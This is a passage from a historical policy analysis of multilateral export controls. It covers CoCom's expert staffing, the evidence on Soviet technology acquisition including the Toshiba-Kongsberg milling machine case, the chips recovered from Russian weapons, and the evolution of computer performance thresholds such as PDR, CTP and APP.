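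Secret intelligence was a harder problem, because the deficiency criterion depended on knowledge of Soviet factories, and much of that knowledge came from sources that governments protected. Engineers in Paris could have established that a milling machine was accurate to 5 microns, but they would have depended on national agencies to tell them whether a submarine yard needed it. Members might also have disliked a central staff whose published or leaked opinions contradicted their own, and some would have wondered how independent a staff housed in an American embassy building was.

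A standing group of defence experts has much better access to intelligence, and its members know the weapons that an item might improve. They are less able to judge whether a buyer can get the item elsewhere. In the negotiations of the early 1980s, American officials argued that networked personal computers could improve Soviet military command. The British and Japanese replied that Moscow could buy the technology in shops in Singapore, Hong Kong, Sweden or Austria. Defence experts could assess the American argument themselves, but they would need to ask people who sell computers whether the technology was available in those places.

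Defence ministries also have an interest in a longer control list, since they benefit from it and do not lose the export sales. A group made up mostly of defence officials is therefore more useful for describing military uses than for deciding which controls are worth their cost.

Experts sent from capitals cost the organisation almost nothing, and governments accept them readily because they follow national instructions. Those instructions also mean that the experts are not fully independent. In 1983, Britain's positions often followed its commercial interests. It strongly opposed an interim ban on exporting robotics know-how, partly because its industry regarded Eastern Europe as an important market. It had no commercial interest in large floating dry docks, which the Soviet navy used to support its fleet in distant areas. Britain was willing to support a control on these docks if the other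 members agreed, even though British officials acknowledged that there was no technological gap between East and West and that large docks were available outside CoCom. CoCom added large floating dry docks to its list.

National experts can correct one another, as the dispute over submarine pipes shows. A single central body might have repeated an American mistake about Soviet factories, but a British agency with separate information could challenge it. This works only if several countries can produce their own assessments and keep their experts between reviews. The American government had struggled to keep its experts before CoCom switched to continuous review.

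Industry committees know most about current products and foreign competitors, and their members usually work without pay. Governments can limit the members' conflict of interest, as the United States did in 1989, when it first let industry representatives take part in CoCom negotiations. Its guidelines kept them from learning which companies were involved in cases before CoCom and from dealing with specific foreign licence cases. Freedenberg proposed similar rules for a permanent industry advisory system at CoCom's headquarters.

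Expert advice has little effect when officials have already decided. In the 1980s, engineers from companies such as Intel and Hewlett-Packard served on the semiconductor committee and repeatedly recommended changes to the controls on chipmaking equipment, almost all without result. The notable exception was a saw for cutting silicon wafers, which the government decontrolled in 1987. Freedenberg explains that the Defense Department had decided as a matter of policy not to relax controls on anything involved in making chips. Members became demoralised, and some left or stopped preparing properly. The government also reduced the committees' expertise by limiting members to four consecutive years and sometimes giving out seats as political rewards.

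Industry advice had more influence once politics changed. In 1989 a committee with a chairman from General Electric recommended freer exports of telecommunications equipment, computers and machine tools, and Lewis reports that the Bush administration used parts of this advice in mid-1990. The administration now wanted a shorter list anyway, so its use of the advice does not show that the advice had improved.

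No single staffing arrangement is best for every part of an assessment, so it makes sense to divide the work. Defence and intelligence experts from member countries can judge how much an item would help an adversary, and industry can provide facts about products and suppliers. A small central staff can check technical definitions, keep records and help countries that have few specialists. CoCom drew on national experts and industry in some form but had very little central staff of this kind, even though such a staff would not have removed any government's veto.

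### What today's control bodies chose

The Wassenaar Arrangement kept CoCom's basic division of work. National specialists discuss proposals in its Experts Group, and a small secretariat in Vienna supports their meetings but does not decide which goods are strategically significant. A government that cannot assess an item itself must still rely on its companies, on academics or on another member's account.

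The Missile Technology Control Regime has no secretariat. The French foreign ministry distributes its papers, and technical experts from member countries meet to consider changes to its control list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also relies on a group of national technical experts, and Japan's mission in Vienna handles much of the administration. Neither body has a permanent technical staff of its own.

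The European Union is more centralised because the European Commission employs permanent officials who prepare the EU control list. The Commission also chairs the Dual-Use Coordination Group, to which every member state appoints a representative, and national experts have worked in separate groups on subjects such as surveillance technology. But the Commission's staff did not replace national judgement when the EU went beyond the Wassenaar list in 2025, because the EU was acting on commitments that the member states had made.

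National experts can probably share less intelligence in Wassenaar than they could in CoCom, because Russia is a member. In CoCom, a British official who believed that Soviet factories could already make certain pipes could explain this to allies, at least in outline. A British official at Wassenaar meetings in Vienna is unlikely to discuss what British intelligence knows about Russian factories in front of Russian experts. Governments can share such information privately with allies beforehand, but the Experts Group as a whole has to work with weaker evidence.

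Better staffing would not fix problems with the existing bodies' membership or mandates. Wolf and Weinstein, writing in the export-control journal WorldECR, point to Russia's disruptive membership and to the bodies' narrow mandates. They argue that these mandates do not let members act against China's efforts to dominate key technologies or the misuse of commercial technology to abuse human rights. An engineer in the Experts Group can describe what a chip does but cannot add an economic or human rights purpose that the members have never agreed on.

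### National capacity in the United States

The international bodies depend on national experts, so their assessments can be no better than those experts' work. In the United States, the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) does much of the Pentagon's share of this work. Lewis called it the department's main technology watchdog and said it had traditionally been very influential. By June 1990, when the American government accepted large cuts to CoCom's list, some speculated that DTSA had lost credibility within the administration.

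DTSA still works on multilateral control lists. According to DTSA's *International Engagement Directorate*, one division covers the Wassenaar Arrangement and the missile, nuclear, and chemical and biological control bodies. The same division also handles patent security, civil nuclear agreements, foreign investment reviews and the protection of NATO secrets. The directorate consults DTSA's technical specialists, so the negotiators may not be the people who understand the product. The description gives no staff numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how many people assess proposed controls.

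The Commerce Department had ten advisory committees when Freedenberg counted them, but *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*, from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), now lists only two. One advises on emerging technology across every category of the American control list, and the other on simplifying regulations. Members are still unpaid and may serve no more than four consecutive years. BIS does not say how many members there are.

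The two committees are supposed to hold about eight meetings a year between them, compared with roughly 80 around 1990. BIS lists no upcoming meetings. The department may get advice from companies in other ways, and the old semiconductor committee met often without achieving much. But the ten earlier committees included separate ones for computers, telecommunications, materials and semiconductors. A single committee covering everything from alloys to AI chips will have few members who know any one product well.

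## What later evidence showed about the assessments

Experts who put an item on the control list are predicting what an adversary would do with it. Testing that prediction requires later evidence of whether the adversary used the item, whether the item made a difference to its forces, and whether a control would have kept the adversary from getting it. An item can pass one of these tests and fail another. A Soviet shipyard might have used a Western lathe that did nothing its own lathes could not do. It might also have relied on a drawing that a spy had photographed, which customs checks could not have prevented.

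### The Soviet Union's own accounts

The best evidence came from a KGB officer code-named Farewell, who in 1981 gave the West detailed papers on how the Soviet Union selected, bought and stole Western technology. The CIA's secret 1982 study, *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications*, described a massive, centrally coordinated effort. The fullest public account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which drew on the Farewell papers.

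Design bureaus in 12 defence industries asked for particular Western products or documents. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development, turned these requests into lists, set aside money, and assigned them to intelligence services or trade bodies. The ministries later evaluated what they had received, and the commission compiled their results in an annual report. The American figures are therefore largely Soviet officials' assessments of their own programme. For 1976–80 they include the following:

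- Collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests.
- They obtained more than 30,000 pieces of hardware and 400,000 documents. About half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents helped to improve military equipment.
- The industries saved 1.4 billion roubles in research costs. Two ministries, responsible for armour and aviation, accounted for almost half a billion roubles, which the Defense Department equated with $800 million of research.

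By the early 1980s, Western technology was benefiting more than 5,000 military research projects a year. According to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, as reported by the Los Angeles Times (1985), Western material eliminated or shortened research stages in 27 per cent of the projects, started new projects in 5 per cent and redirected 2 per cent. In the remaining 66 per cent it raised the "technical level", which could mean anything from a much better radar to a slightly better component.

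The ministries calculated savings from the research stages they had skipped, the time they had gained and the new technical approaches they had adopted. They counted each saving only in the year of acquisition and probably left out capital costs, so the totals may be too low. But Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to make themselves look important. The Defense Department thought the estimates were conservative overall, but it had no independent figures to check them against. Its dollar figures add another uncertainty, because it valued a rouble at about $1.60 when measuring research savings and at about $2.80 when measuring the budget for Western purchases.

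Research savings also do not measure how much the weapons improved. Weinberger said the Soviets were advancing their military programmes "by several years". In the department's best example, documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet designers about five years and $55 million of research. Yet the same white paper states that the basic time for fielding advanced weapons had stayed about the same. The Soviets benefited through more sophisticated weapons and resources freed for other projects.

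Export controls could have done little about the F-18 documents, because spies obtained them. Soviet and East European intelligence services met about 90 per cent of the requests that Soviet officials considered most significant. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, part of their 1987 study, concluded that espionage was the most valuable channel and that export controls offered no solution to it. By 1990, according to the National Academies, illegal diversions of exported goods and legal purchases in third countries had become the main channels, because so much of the technology the Soviet Union needed had become dual-use. This made controls more relevant to Soviet acquisitions, but only if countries outside CoCom cooperated.

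Soviet officials estimated that about 70 per cent of the Western items they acquired were subject to national security export controls. CoCom's members had evidently identified many of the things that Soviet arms industries wanted, but had failed to withhold them. Members had judged the other 30 per cent harmless or had not considered them. The 70 per cent share was about the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, when controls were looser. The figure excludes attempts that the controls blocked, so it does not prove that the tightening failed.

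Some evidence suggests that controls had an effect. The Soviet Union met only about a third of its requests for Western technology in a given year, and intelligence agencies estimated that it paid at least twice the market price for illegal dual-use goods. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* inferred that controls hindered Soviet buyers and raised their costs but rarely stopped them completely. Nobody knew whether delays in getting Western technology had held up any Soviet weapon.

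### Copies and production equipment

As the National Academies noted in 1991, the Soviet Union rarely put Western hardware directly into its weapons, so recovering a Soviet missile and finding no American parts would have proved little about the value of American technology. Soviet engineers often copied Western products or used them in factories and laboratories, as these examples from the Defense Department show:

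| Western item | Reported Soviet use | Who obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete set of equipment for making printed circuit boards | Copied for 11 production lines in the missile, armour and radar industries | Foreign trade ministry |
| Technology for making fibreglass | High-pressure air tanks for submarines | KGB, military intelligence and foreign trade ministry |
| Acoustic spectrum analyser | Making submarines quieter | Military intelligence |
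| Documents on the American Mark 48 torpedo | Anti-submarine torpedo | Military intelligence |

The Soviet Union copied ordinary chips, among other products. One Soviet microprocessor was a modified version of the Intel 8080A, and its makers imitated the American part number. Chips copied directly from a Texas Instruments family had been in Soviet strategic and tactical systems since the mid-1970s.

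The Defense Department concluded that protecting dual-use products was as important as protecting know-how, which contradicted the Bucy report of 1976. The National Academies disagreed with the department. They pointed out that American companies needed much care and time to reproduce a product at a foreign subsidiary, even when they had every manufacturing detail. They also doubted that diverting a few units of most products would matter much militarily, but made an exception for keystone equipment, such as precision ball-bearing grinders.

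Both views fit part of the evidence. Soviet engineers had copied simple chips, but even the white paper predicted that copying would become much harder once a chip had hundreds of thousands of connections. The significance of a single sample thus depended on how complicated the product was and what the buyer's factories could already do. American analysts often misjudged the buyer. As late as 1991, the National Academies found that export-control analysts tended to rely on "mirror image" assumptions, inferring Soviet needs from Western weapons instead of Soviet ones.

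### The value of a refused licence

The Defense Department also commissioned a study, published in 1985, that estimated the financial effect of the controls. Military and technical experts selected 79 cases from 2,000 licence applications, most of them for exports directly to the Soviet bloc. All 79 were rejected applications for state-of-the-art technology that Soviet engineers could probably have copied. The experts estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years, or about $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. They also estimated that the United States and its allies would have had to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to counter the resulting Soviet improvements.

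According to the National Academies, this was the only major attempt to quantify the benefits of controls, but they gave several reasons to doubt it:

- The experts did not check whether the Soviet Union had obtained the technology in another way, or could have done so.
- They did not establish that Soviet industry could have exploited it.
- They assumed that refusing a licence meant denying the technology, which becomes less realistic every year.
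- They only partly stated their criteria, and the Defense Department did not supply the supporting data when the Academies asked for it.

Because of these gaps, the study measured the possible value of the technology rather than the effect of the refusals. If Soviet buyers got half of the items from Austria a year later, for example, the refusals would have gained the West one year instead of thirteen on those items.

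The report also claimed that the whole Soviet acquisition programme cost the West perhaps $20 billion to $50 billion a year. The Academies found nothing in the report to support this, but the claim lasted a long time in the policy debate. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* repeated it as a Pentagon estimate of the cost to Western defence budgets.

Richard Perle dismissed the Academies' report because executives from companies such as Hewlett-Packard sat on the panel. According to the Los Angeles Times, he called its authors "largely interested parties" and complained of unproven assertions. The panel also included a former defense secretary and a former director of the National Security Agency. The members' interests were a good reason to check the report's cost estimates, but pointing to those interests did not answer the report's criticism of the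 Pentagon's figures. Releasing the data behind those figures would have been a better reply.

The 79 cases do support a more modest conclusion. The Academies thought that most of the benefits of controls probably came from a narrow range of products. Their analysis of 1,618 American licence applications suggests that officials spent much of their effort on other products. Two-thirds of the applications were for items that CoCom countries could sell to China without the committee's prior approval. For exports outside the communist bloc, officials took about as long over less critical items as over more critical ones. An American customs officer abroad told the panel that he and his colleagues spent most of their time "chasing after PCs".

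### The technology gap

Another way to judge the controls is by whether the Soviet Union caught up. In 1987 the National Academies estimated that it was 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology, with no sign that it was closing the gap. The Defense Department rated the United States ahead in 13 of 20 militarily relevant areas in 1986 and in 15 of 20 in 1990. The 1990 list dropped nuclear warheads and divided materials into two areas, so part of the American gain may come from the change in categories.

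The Pentagon described the trend differently in public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*, it warned in a study that the gap in the quality of military hardware was closing rapidly. Both assessments may be partly right. The Academies were estimating the underlying technology, and they acknowledged that many fielded Soviet weapons were as modern as Western ones because the Soviet Union gave military production priority.

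Neither assessment shows what the controls achieved. Soviet industry had internal reasons for falling behind, such as weak incentives to innovate, secrecy that kept scientists apart, and managers' fear of missing production quotas. The Academies suggested that relying on outdated Western equipment, especially in computing, might have preserved or widened the lag. If so, some of the sales that controls failed to stop helped the Soviet Union less than its ministries reported. Isolating the effect of the controls would require comparing how Soviet factories performed with how they would have performed given free access to Western goods, and no such comparison exists.

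### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most famous violation of CoCom's rules began with Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections. It approached a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, which approached the Toshiba Machine Company, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes two sets of equipment:

| Date | Equipment | Price | Installation in Leningrad |
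|---|---|---|---|
| April 1981 | Four milling machines that could move along nine axes at once and shape propellers up to 30 feet across | $17.4 million | Two by December 1983, the others later |
| April 1983 | Four large five-axis propeller milling machines | $10.7 million | All working by late 1984 |

The Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied computer controllers and software for Toshiba Machine's nine-axis machine tools. CoCom members could not sell the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more independent axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had only two. The stated customer was a civilian electricity utility. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controllers were for less capable machines and labelled them as spare parts. Both governments approved the exports.

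Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki tried to blackmail those involved and eventually contacted CoCom. In the other, the Pentagon noticed quieter Soviet submarines and connected this with other evidence. Only the second account provides independent evidence of a military effect. An investigation that Toshiba commissioned from a New York law firm confirmed much of the conspiracy. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reported that the investigation found that machine tools had been disguised, whistle-blowers stifled and records burned.

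The Soviet Union certainly used the machines. King's College places all the nine-axis machines in Leningrad's Baltic factory, though their later whereabouts are disputed, and Kongsberg's side of the deal included a five-year service agreement. In 1991 the National Academies went further, stating as fact that the machines had mass-produced quieter propellers, which "substantially decreased" America's ability to track Soviet submarines, but they cited no acoustic measurements.

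Soviet submarines appear to have been getting quieter before the sale. The Defense Department's 1985 white paper, published before the Toshiba affair became public, listed Western analysers that the Soviet Union had acquired in the late 1970s for submarine quieting. The Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was also much quieter than its predecessors. According to The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III*, some naval circles called these boats "Walker submarines" because they attributed the improvement to John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union. The milling machines reached Leningrad in 1983, so they could not have made the original propellers of submarines already at sea by then.

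The Soviet Union also had its own specialists in ship acoustics. According to a Soviet account published by the Naval Submarine League, an American association, a defence ministry department worked on the subject and had to create its own training because no Soviet institution taught it.

The machines may still have sped up this work. A propeller is only one source of a submarine's noise, but a navy can replace it without building a new boat. Another Naval Submarine League text reports that the newer Akula and Sierra classes approached the quietness of some later American submarines under certain operating conditions. This fits the Pentagon's claim, but one would also expect it from a quieting programme that had been running for years.

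The published estimates of the damage are inconclusive. King's College cites an allegation that Soviet submarines became twenty times quieter, which is a reduction of about 13 decibels if it refers to sound power, or about 26 if it refers to sound pressure. Estimates of the harm to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion. One can reasonably say only that the machines probably helped Soviet shipyards make better propellers, since nobody has publicly separated their contribution from the rest of the quieting programme.

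CoCom had assessed this item correctly, since its rules already covered the machines. They also looked easy to control, because each nine-axis machine was two storeys high and weighed over 220 tonnes. Enforcement failed because officials relied on the companies' descriptions, and a technical inspection before shipment might have stopped the sale. Soviet buyers might still have obtained such machines for Leningrad from another supplier. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that a Norwegian inquiry had found several Western companies involved in a much wider pattern of illegal sales.

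### Ordinary chips in Russian weapons

CoCom's members worried about simple chips as well as large machines, without good evidence of their military value. The National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* records that the panel asked the Defense Department why low-level products such as some memory chips were militarily significant, but received no information.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 produced the kind of evidence that the panel had lacked. Investigators took apart missiles and drones recovered from the battlefield and found many Western-designed components, often ordinary commercial chips that no Wassenaar threshold covered. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan used these findings to draw up the Common High Priority List, a ranking of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. The version of February 2024 has 50 entries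 in four tiers:

| Tier | Goods | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Critical to precision-guided weapons; Russia cannot make enough itself, and few companies worldwide can |
| 2 | Other electronics, such as radio and navigation equipment | Russia may make some of these but prefers foreign versions |
| 3 | Further electronic components, and mechanical parts such as bearings | Found in Russian weapons, but often available from more suppliers |
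| 4 | Equipment for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools | Useful for producing weapons and their components |

The governments base the ranking only partly on parts recovered from the battlefield. They also consider what Russia can make itself and how many other suppliers exist, much as CoCom's members considered Soviet deficiencies and foreign availability. Tier 4 includes milling machines, which stay in factories, so recovered parts could hardly be the basis for that tier.

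The entries are customs codes, the numbers traders use to classify goods at borders, and they set no limits on speed or accuracy. A single Tier 1 code covers processors and controllers, from a cheap washing-machine chip to a much faster computer chip. Such codes would be a poor threshold for worldwide licensing because they would catch an enormous amount of harmless trade. They work better for an embargo on one country and for spotting suspicious orders. If a new trading company in a country near Russia orders large numbers of Tier 1 chips, the exporter has a reason to ask who will use them.

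A foreign chip inside a missile proves that Russia used it, so it is more direct evidence than the Soviet savings figures. It also shows that the pattern the Academies described in 1991 no longer holds, since Russian manufacturers now put foreign chips directly into weapons. But investigators examine only the weapons they recover, and they can identify a chip marked with a Western company's name more easily than an unmarked one. The finds are therefore a poor measure of how much Russia depends on Western parts compared with Chinese or Russian ones.

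Finding a chip in a weapon also does not show that the weapon needed that particular model. Losing the chip hardly matters if Russian engineers can replace it with a Chinese one after a week's work, but it could hold up production for months if they have to redesign and retest the guidance system. Tier 1 reflects a judgement that its chips are hard to replace, although a customs code is too broad to show which ones.

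Whether an export control would have stopped a chip found in a Russian missile depends partly on when Russia bought it. Many chips carry a code that shows when they were made. A chip made after the 2022 bans must have got past them, while an older one may have come from stocks that Russia bought legally.

Trade figures can show whether the bans made chips scarcer or more expensive, but they are easy to misread. Suppose Russia still spends $100 million a year on a certain chip, as it did before the bans, but the price has doubled. It now gets half as many chips for the same money. That would be an effect of the bans, but it would reduce missile production only if arms factories could not take the remaining chips from civilian manufacturers.

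The recovered weapons also show a limit of performance-based control thresholds. A guidance system needs a reliable chip that is fast enough, and may gain little from one ten times faster. A threshold set to catch the most powerful processors will therefore miss many of the chips that missiles use.

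## How computing power became a control threshold

Governments have used performance thresholds to control computer exports since around 1970, although these thresholds miss many of the chips that guide missiles. An exporter rarely knows whether a computer would help a foreign navy hunt submarines, but can calculate its speed from the maker's specifications. A customs officer or an official in another member country can repeat the calculation and should get the same answer.

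Governments have also controlled computers by listing specific machines. From 1984 the United States and Japan kept a joint control list of the ten or so fastest computers. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to regard licensing decisions as arbitrary, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study of computer controls (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold.

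Definitions in words also caused trouble. CoCom's 1984 agreement on computers exempted many "embedded" machines, those built into other equipment. Mann (1985) reported in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* that an American official complained the term was vague. On one reading, the exemption covered nothing that industry built.

A numerical threshold avoids such arguments, but it treats all computers with the same rating as equally dangerous. One may be small enough to process sonar signals aboard a submarine, while another fills a room or has too little memory for the job. Whoever sets the threshold has to judge in advance the military value of every machine with that rating.

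### The processing data rate and the 1984 accord

CoCom's members agreed on new computer rules in Paris on 12 July 1984 and applied them from 1 January 1985. They freed most popular personal computers, such as the Apple II, and extended the embargo to the technology for making computers. The treatment of larger machines depended on their processing data rate (PDR), which expresses speed in millions of bits, or binary digits, per second. Mann gives three of the bands:

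| PDR | Procedure for sales to the Soviet bloc |
|---|---|
| 5–15 | The exporting government decided alone and reported to CoCom monthly |
| 28–48 | CoCom reviewed the sale for 30 days and looked on it favourably if the buyer was suitable |
| Above 48 | The sale needed an exception |

The ceiling of 48 was 50 per cent higher than the previous one, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984). Some of IBM's 4300 series probably fell below the new ceiling. The Pentagon called 48 a "red line" above which sales were in effect banned. Commerce Department officials disagreed, saying that CoCom had explicitly rejected that idea and that the figure only triggered closer scrutiny.

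To find the PDR, officials calculated one rate for whole-number ("fixed-point") arithmetic and one for "floating-point" arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers. The higher result counted. The fixed-point formula was:

PDR = (0.85 × bits in an addition instruction + 0.15 × bits in a multiplication instruction + 0.55 × bits in an operand) ÷ (0.85 × addition time + 0.15 × multiplication time)

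An operand is a number the computer operates on. The weights amount to an assumption that programs do 85 additions for every 15 multiplications. A hypothetical machine with 32-bit instructions and operands that adds in 1 microsecond and multiplies in 5 would have a numerator of 49.6 and a denominator of 1.6. Its PDR would be 31, which puts it in the middle band.

The formula suited computers with a single processor that did one thing at a time. By the late 1980s many machines worked on several calculations at once. Lawrence (1989) found the definitions ambiguous for these machines in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a study for the Commerce Department. In one example from a Pentagon handbook, a different but reasonable view of how instructions overlap cut the calculated time for an addition by 25 per cent. If all the times in the formula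 fell that much, a computer's rating would rise from 40 to 53 and cross the ceiling.

Lawrence also showed that the rules could free the stronger of two machines. Her example used limits for China from the 1987 regulations, which the government had since revised. A licence was possible if a computer had either a PDR of up to 155 and a memory of up to 72 million bits, or a PDR of up to 100 and a memory of up to 134.5 million bits. She compared two machines built from the same processor, rated at 88:

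| | Sixteen processors with separate memories | Two processors with a shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| How the rules counted processors | Each one separately | The first in full, the second at 75 per cent |
| PDR under the rules | 88 | 154 |
| Memory under the rules, in millions of bits | 8 | 80 |
| Result | Exportable | Not exportable |
| Simple sum of the processors' ratings | 1,408 | 176 |

One possible remedy was to measure speed instead of calculating it. The Commerce Department asked the National Bureau of Standards whether officials could replace part of the PDR with benchmarks, which are timed test programs. A benchmark measures a machine's actual performance, but the result also depends on how well the software is written. According to Goodman and colleagues, CoCom's members did not want hardware controls to depend on software, so they adopted another formula.

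### Composite theoretical performance

In June 1990 CoCom chose composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The calculation starts with the number of operations that a processor can perform each second. Officials multiply this rate by a factor that depends on word length, the number of bits in each number the processor handles:

Factor = 1/3 + word length ÷ 96

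An operation on 64-bit numbers counts in full, one on 32-bit numbers as two-thirds, and one on 16-bit numbers as half. When processors share a memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others at 75 per cent. Four 64-bit processors that share a memory and each perform 200 million operations a second have a CTP of 200 + 3 × 150, or 650 Mtops.

CTP could rate both small and large computers, but the thresholds were soon out of date. According to the Washington Monthly, a computer above 12.5 Mtops needed an American export licence in the early 1990s. That was the level of an ordinary machine with an Intel 486 chip. By the summer of 1993, manufacturers were preparing to mass-produce computers of about 200 Mtops, which exceeded the 195 Mtops that the United States and Japan had used to define a supercomputer two years earlier.

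The American government raised the supercomputer threshold to 1,500 Mtops in February 1994, though officials had originally wanted 2,000 (Bureau of Export Administration 1994). An appendix to the National Academies' 1991 study had already described fixed thresholds for supercomputers as obsolete, but the main panel did not adopt the appendix as its own finding.

### A threshold between supply and need

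None of these thresholds came with a public account of why it was higher or lower than another. In 1995 the Commerce and Defense departments asked Goodman and colleagues to supply a method. They started from three premises, all of which must hold if computer controls are to make sense:

- some important military problems need high-performance computers;
- some countries of concern have the scientists and armed forces to make use of such computers;
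- governments can control who gets them.

These premises put a lower and an upper limit on a sensible threshold. If it is too low, governments try to control machines that anyone can buy. They leave machines needed for important military work uncontrolled if it is too high.

The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can no longer keep from countries of concern. To estimate it, Goodman and colleagues considered a machine's size and price, the number sold, the sales channels and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. Supercomputer makers sold directly to a few customers and helped install the machines. Workstation makers used dealers, so nobody could follow each machine to its user, and on some models the owner could add processors by inserting another circuit board.

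The study assumed that such machines became uncontrollable two years after launch. This gave a lower bound of 4,000–5,000 Mtops for mid-1995, about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. Russia, China and India also built their own fast computers, increasingly from Western chips, but these were not powerful enough to raise the bound.

To find the upper bound, the researchers asked people who did military computing for the smallest machine that would do each job, then looked up its CTP. They asked for the minimum because engineers often use more power than they need. The design of the F-22 fighter, for example, did not strictly require a supercomputer. A job's minimum tends to fall as programmers find better methods, while the computers on open sale get faster. Most jobs eventually drop below the lower bound, and controls can no longer prevent them.

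Most of the roughly 600 research and testing applications in the study's sample already had. A large number needed less than 1,000 Mtops. Ordinary machines were also powerful enough for designing a first nuclear weapon and for much codebreaking, two traditional justifications for the controls. But one group of applications began at about 7,000 Mtops and another at about 10,000. The study compared four ranges for the threshold:

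| Threshold in Mtops | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 4,200–5,000 | Controls whatever is controllable in 1995, but soon becomes obsolete |
| 5,000–7,000 | Gives up very few additional military applications and remains workable through 1996 |
| 7,000–10,000 | Releases computers for developing acoustic sensors and processing certain radar images |
| 10,000–15,000 | Also releases computers for military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts |

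The researchers left the final choice of threshold to the government because it depended on how cautious officials wanted to be. To account for commercial interests, they suggested setting the threshold just above a range in which companies sold many computers and just below one in which many military applications began, though such a point might not exist. Because both bounds changed over time, they called for a new analysis at least once a year.

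The researchers also doubted that CTP would remain a useful measure. It ignored memory, the speed of connections between processors, physical size, and reliability in heat or vibration. They proposed starting with a list of important military applications that ordinary computers could not handle. Officials would then compare a machine's memory, connections, and other features with what those applications required. This would have reflected military value more closely than a single number, but the researchers admitted that much of the necessary data did not exist.

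### The new thresholds and GAO's objections

In January 1996 the American government adopted thresholds that varied by destination. Most computer exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, whatever the computer's speed. For a second group of countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, the limit was 10,000 Mtops. For countries such as Russia and China, it was 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997.

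The result of the new thresholds depended heavily on exporters' ability to tell a civilian buyer from a military one. After they took effect, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Senate subcommittee chairman asked GAO to examine the basis for the thresholds.

One of two main criticisms in GAO's September 1998 report was that the Stanford study lacked empirical evidence for its claim that computers at the lower bound were uncontrollable. For example, the study argued that the cost of tracking them had become intolerable but never estimated it. Its estimates of how many units would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand.

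GAO also objected that the study had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers, although this was part of its assignment. The principal author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. The study contained a rough table of foreign capabilities, but its evidence on computing needs came from American users. The Defense Department did not assess the threat either, because nobody had asked it to. Officials also could not explain why they had set the threshold for military buyers at 2,000 Mtops when the study described anything below 4,000 as uncontrollable.

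The criticism of the evidence is fair, because a two-year rule that determines the lower bound needs more support than a general account of how companies sell workstations. But GAO's own finding on supply does not settle the matter. GAO concluded that Russia and China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign makers without restrictions, since the main foreign competitors were in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had similar controls. Goodman and colleagues were mostly concerned with American machines that escaped controls through dealers and second-hand sales, so both claims could be true. GAO also asked agencies whether countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines and received no evidence that they had. From 1998 the law required officials to check every computer above 2,000 Mtops after delivery to countries such as Russia and China, but these visits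 confirmed only where a machine was, not how the buyer used it, and China had not allowed them.

A later Energy Department study, which GAO summarises, supplied some of the missing military analysis. It found that China's nuclear weapons programme would gain most from faster computers, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. It also found that India and Pakistan might now make better use of machines of 1,000–4,000 Mtops, because their tests in May 1998 had given them data for simulations. A single figure for each application could not reflect how a country's need for computing power varied with its other resources, such as test data.

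Goodman, Wolcott and Homer updated the analysis in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) and judged that the controls were still viable but had become much weaker. Many military applications needed fast computers, but few were at once extremely important, within reach of a country of concern, and dependent on machines that governments could control. By 2002 the American limit for countries such as Russia and China had risen to 190,000 Mtops.

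### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 Wassenaar's members replaced composite theoretical performance (CTP) with adjusted peak performance (APP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the American reasons. CTP was hard to calculate. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly for sound and video, so it could overstate a machine's scientific capability by a factor of two. It also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and which the American government considered more significant for national security.

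Officials had considered simply counting processors, or including memory and connection speeds, as Goodman and colleagues had wanted. They decided that these measures would be hard to define or would require even more confidential data from manufacturers. The new formula counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits:

APP = the sum, over all processors, of 64-bit operations per second × weight

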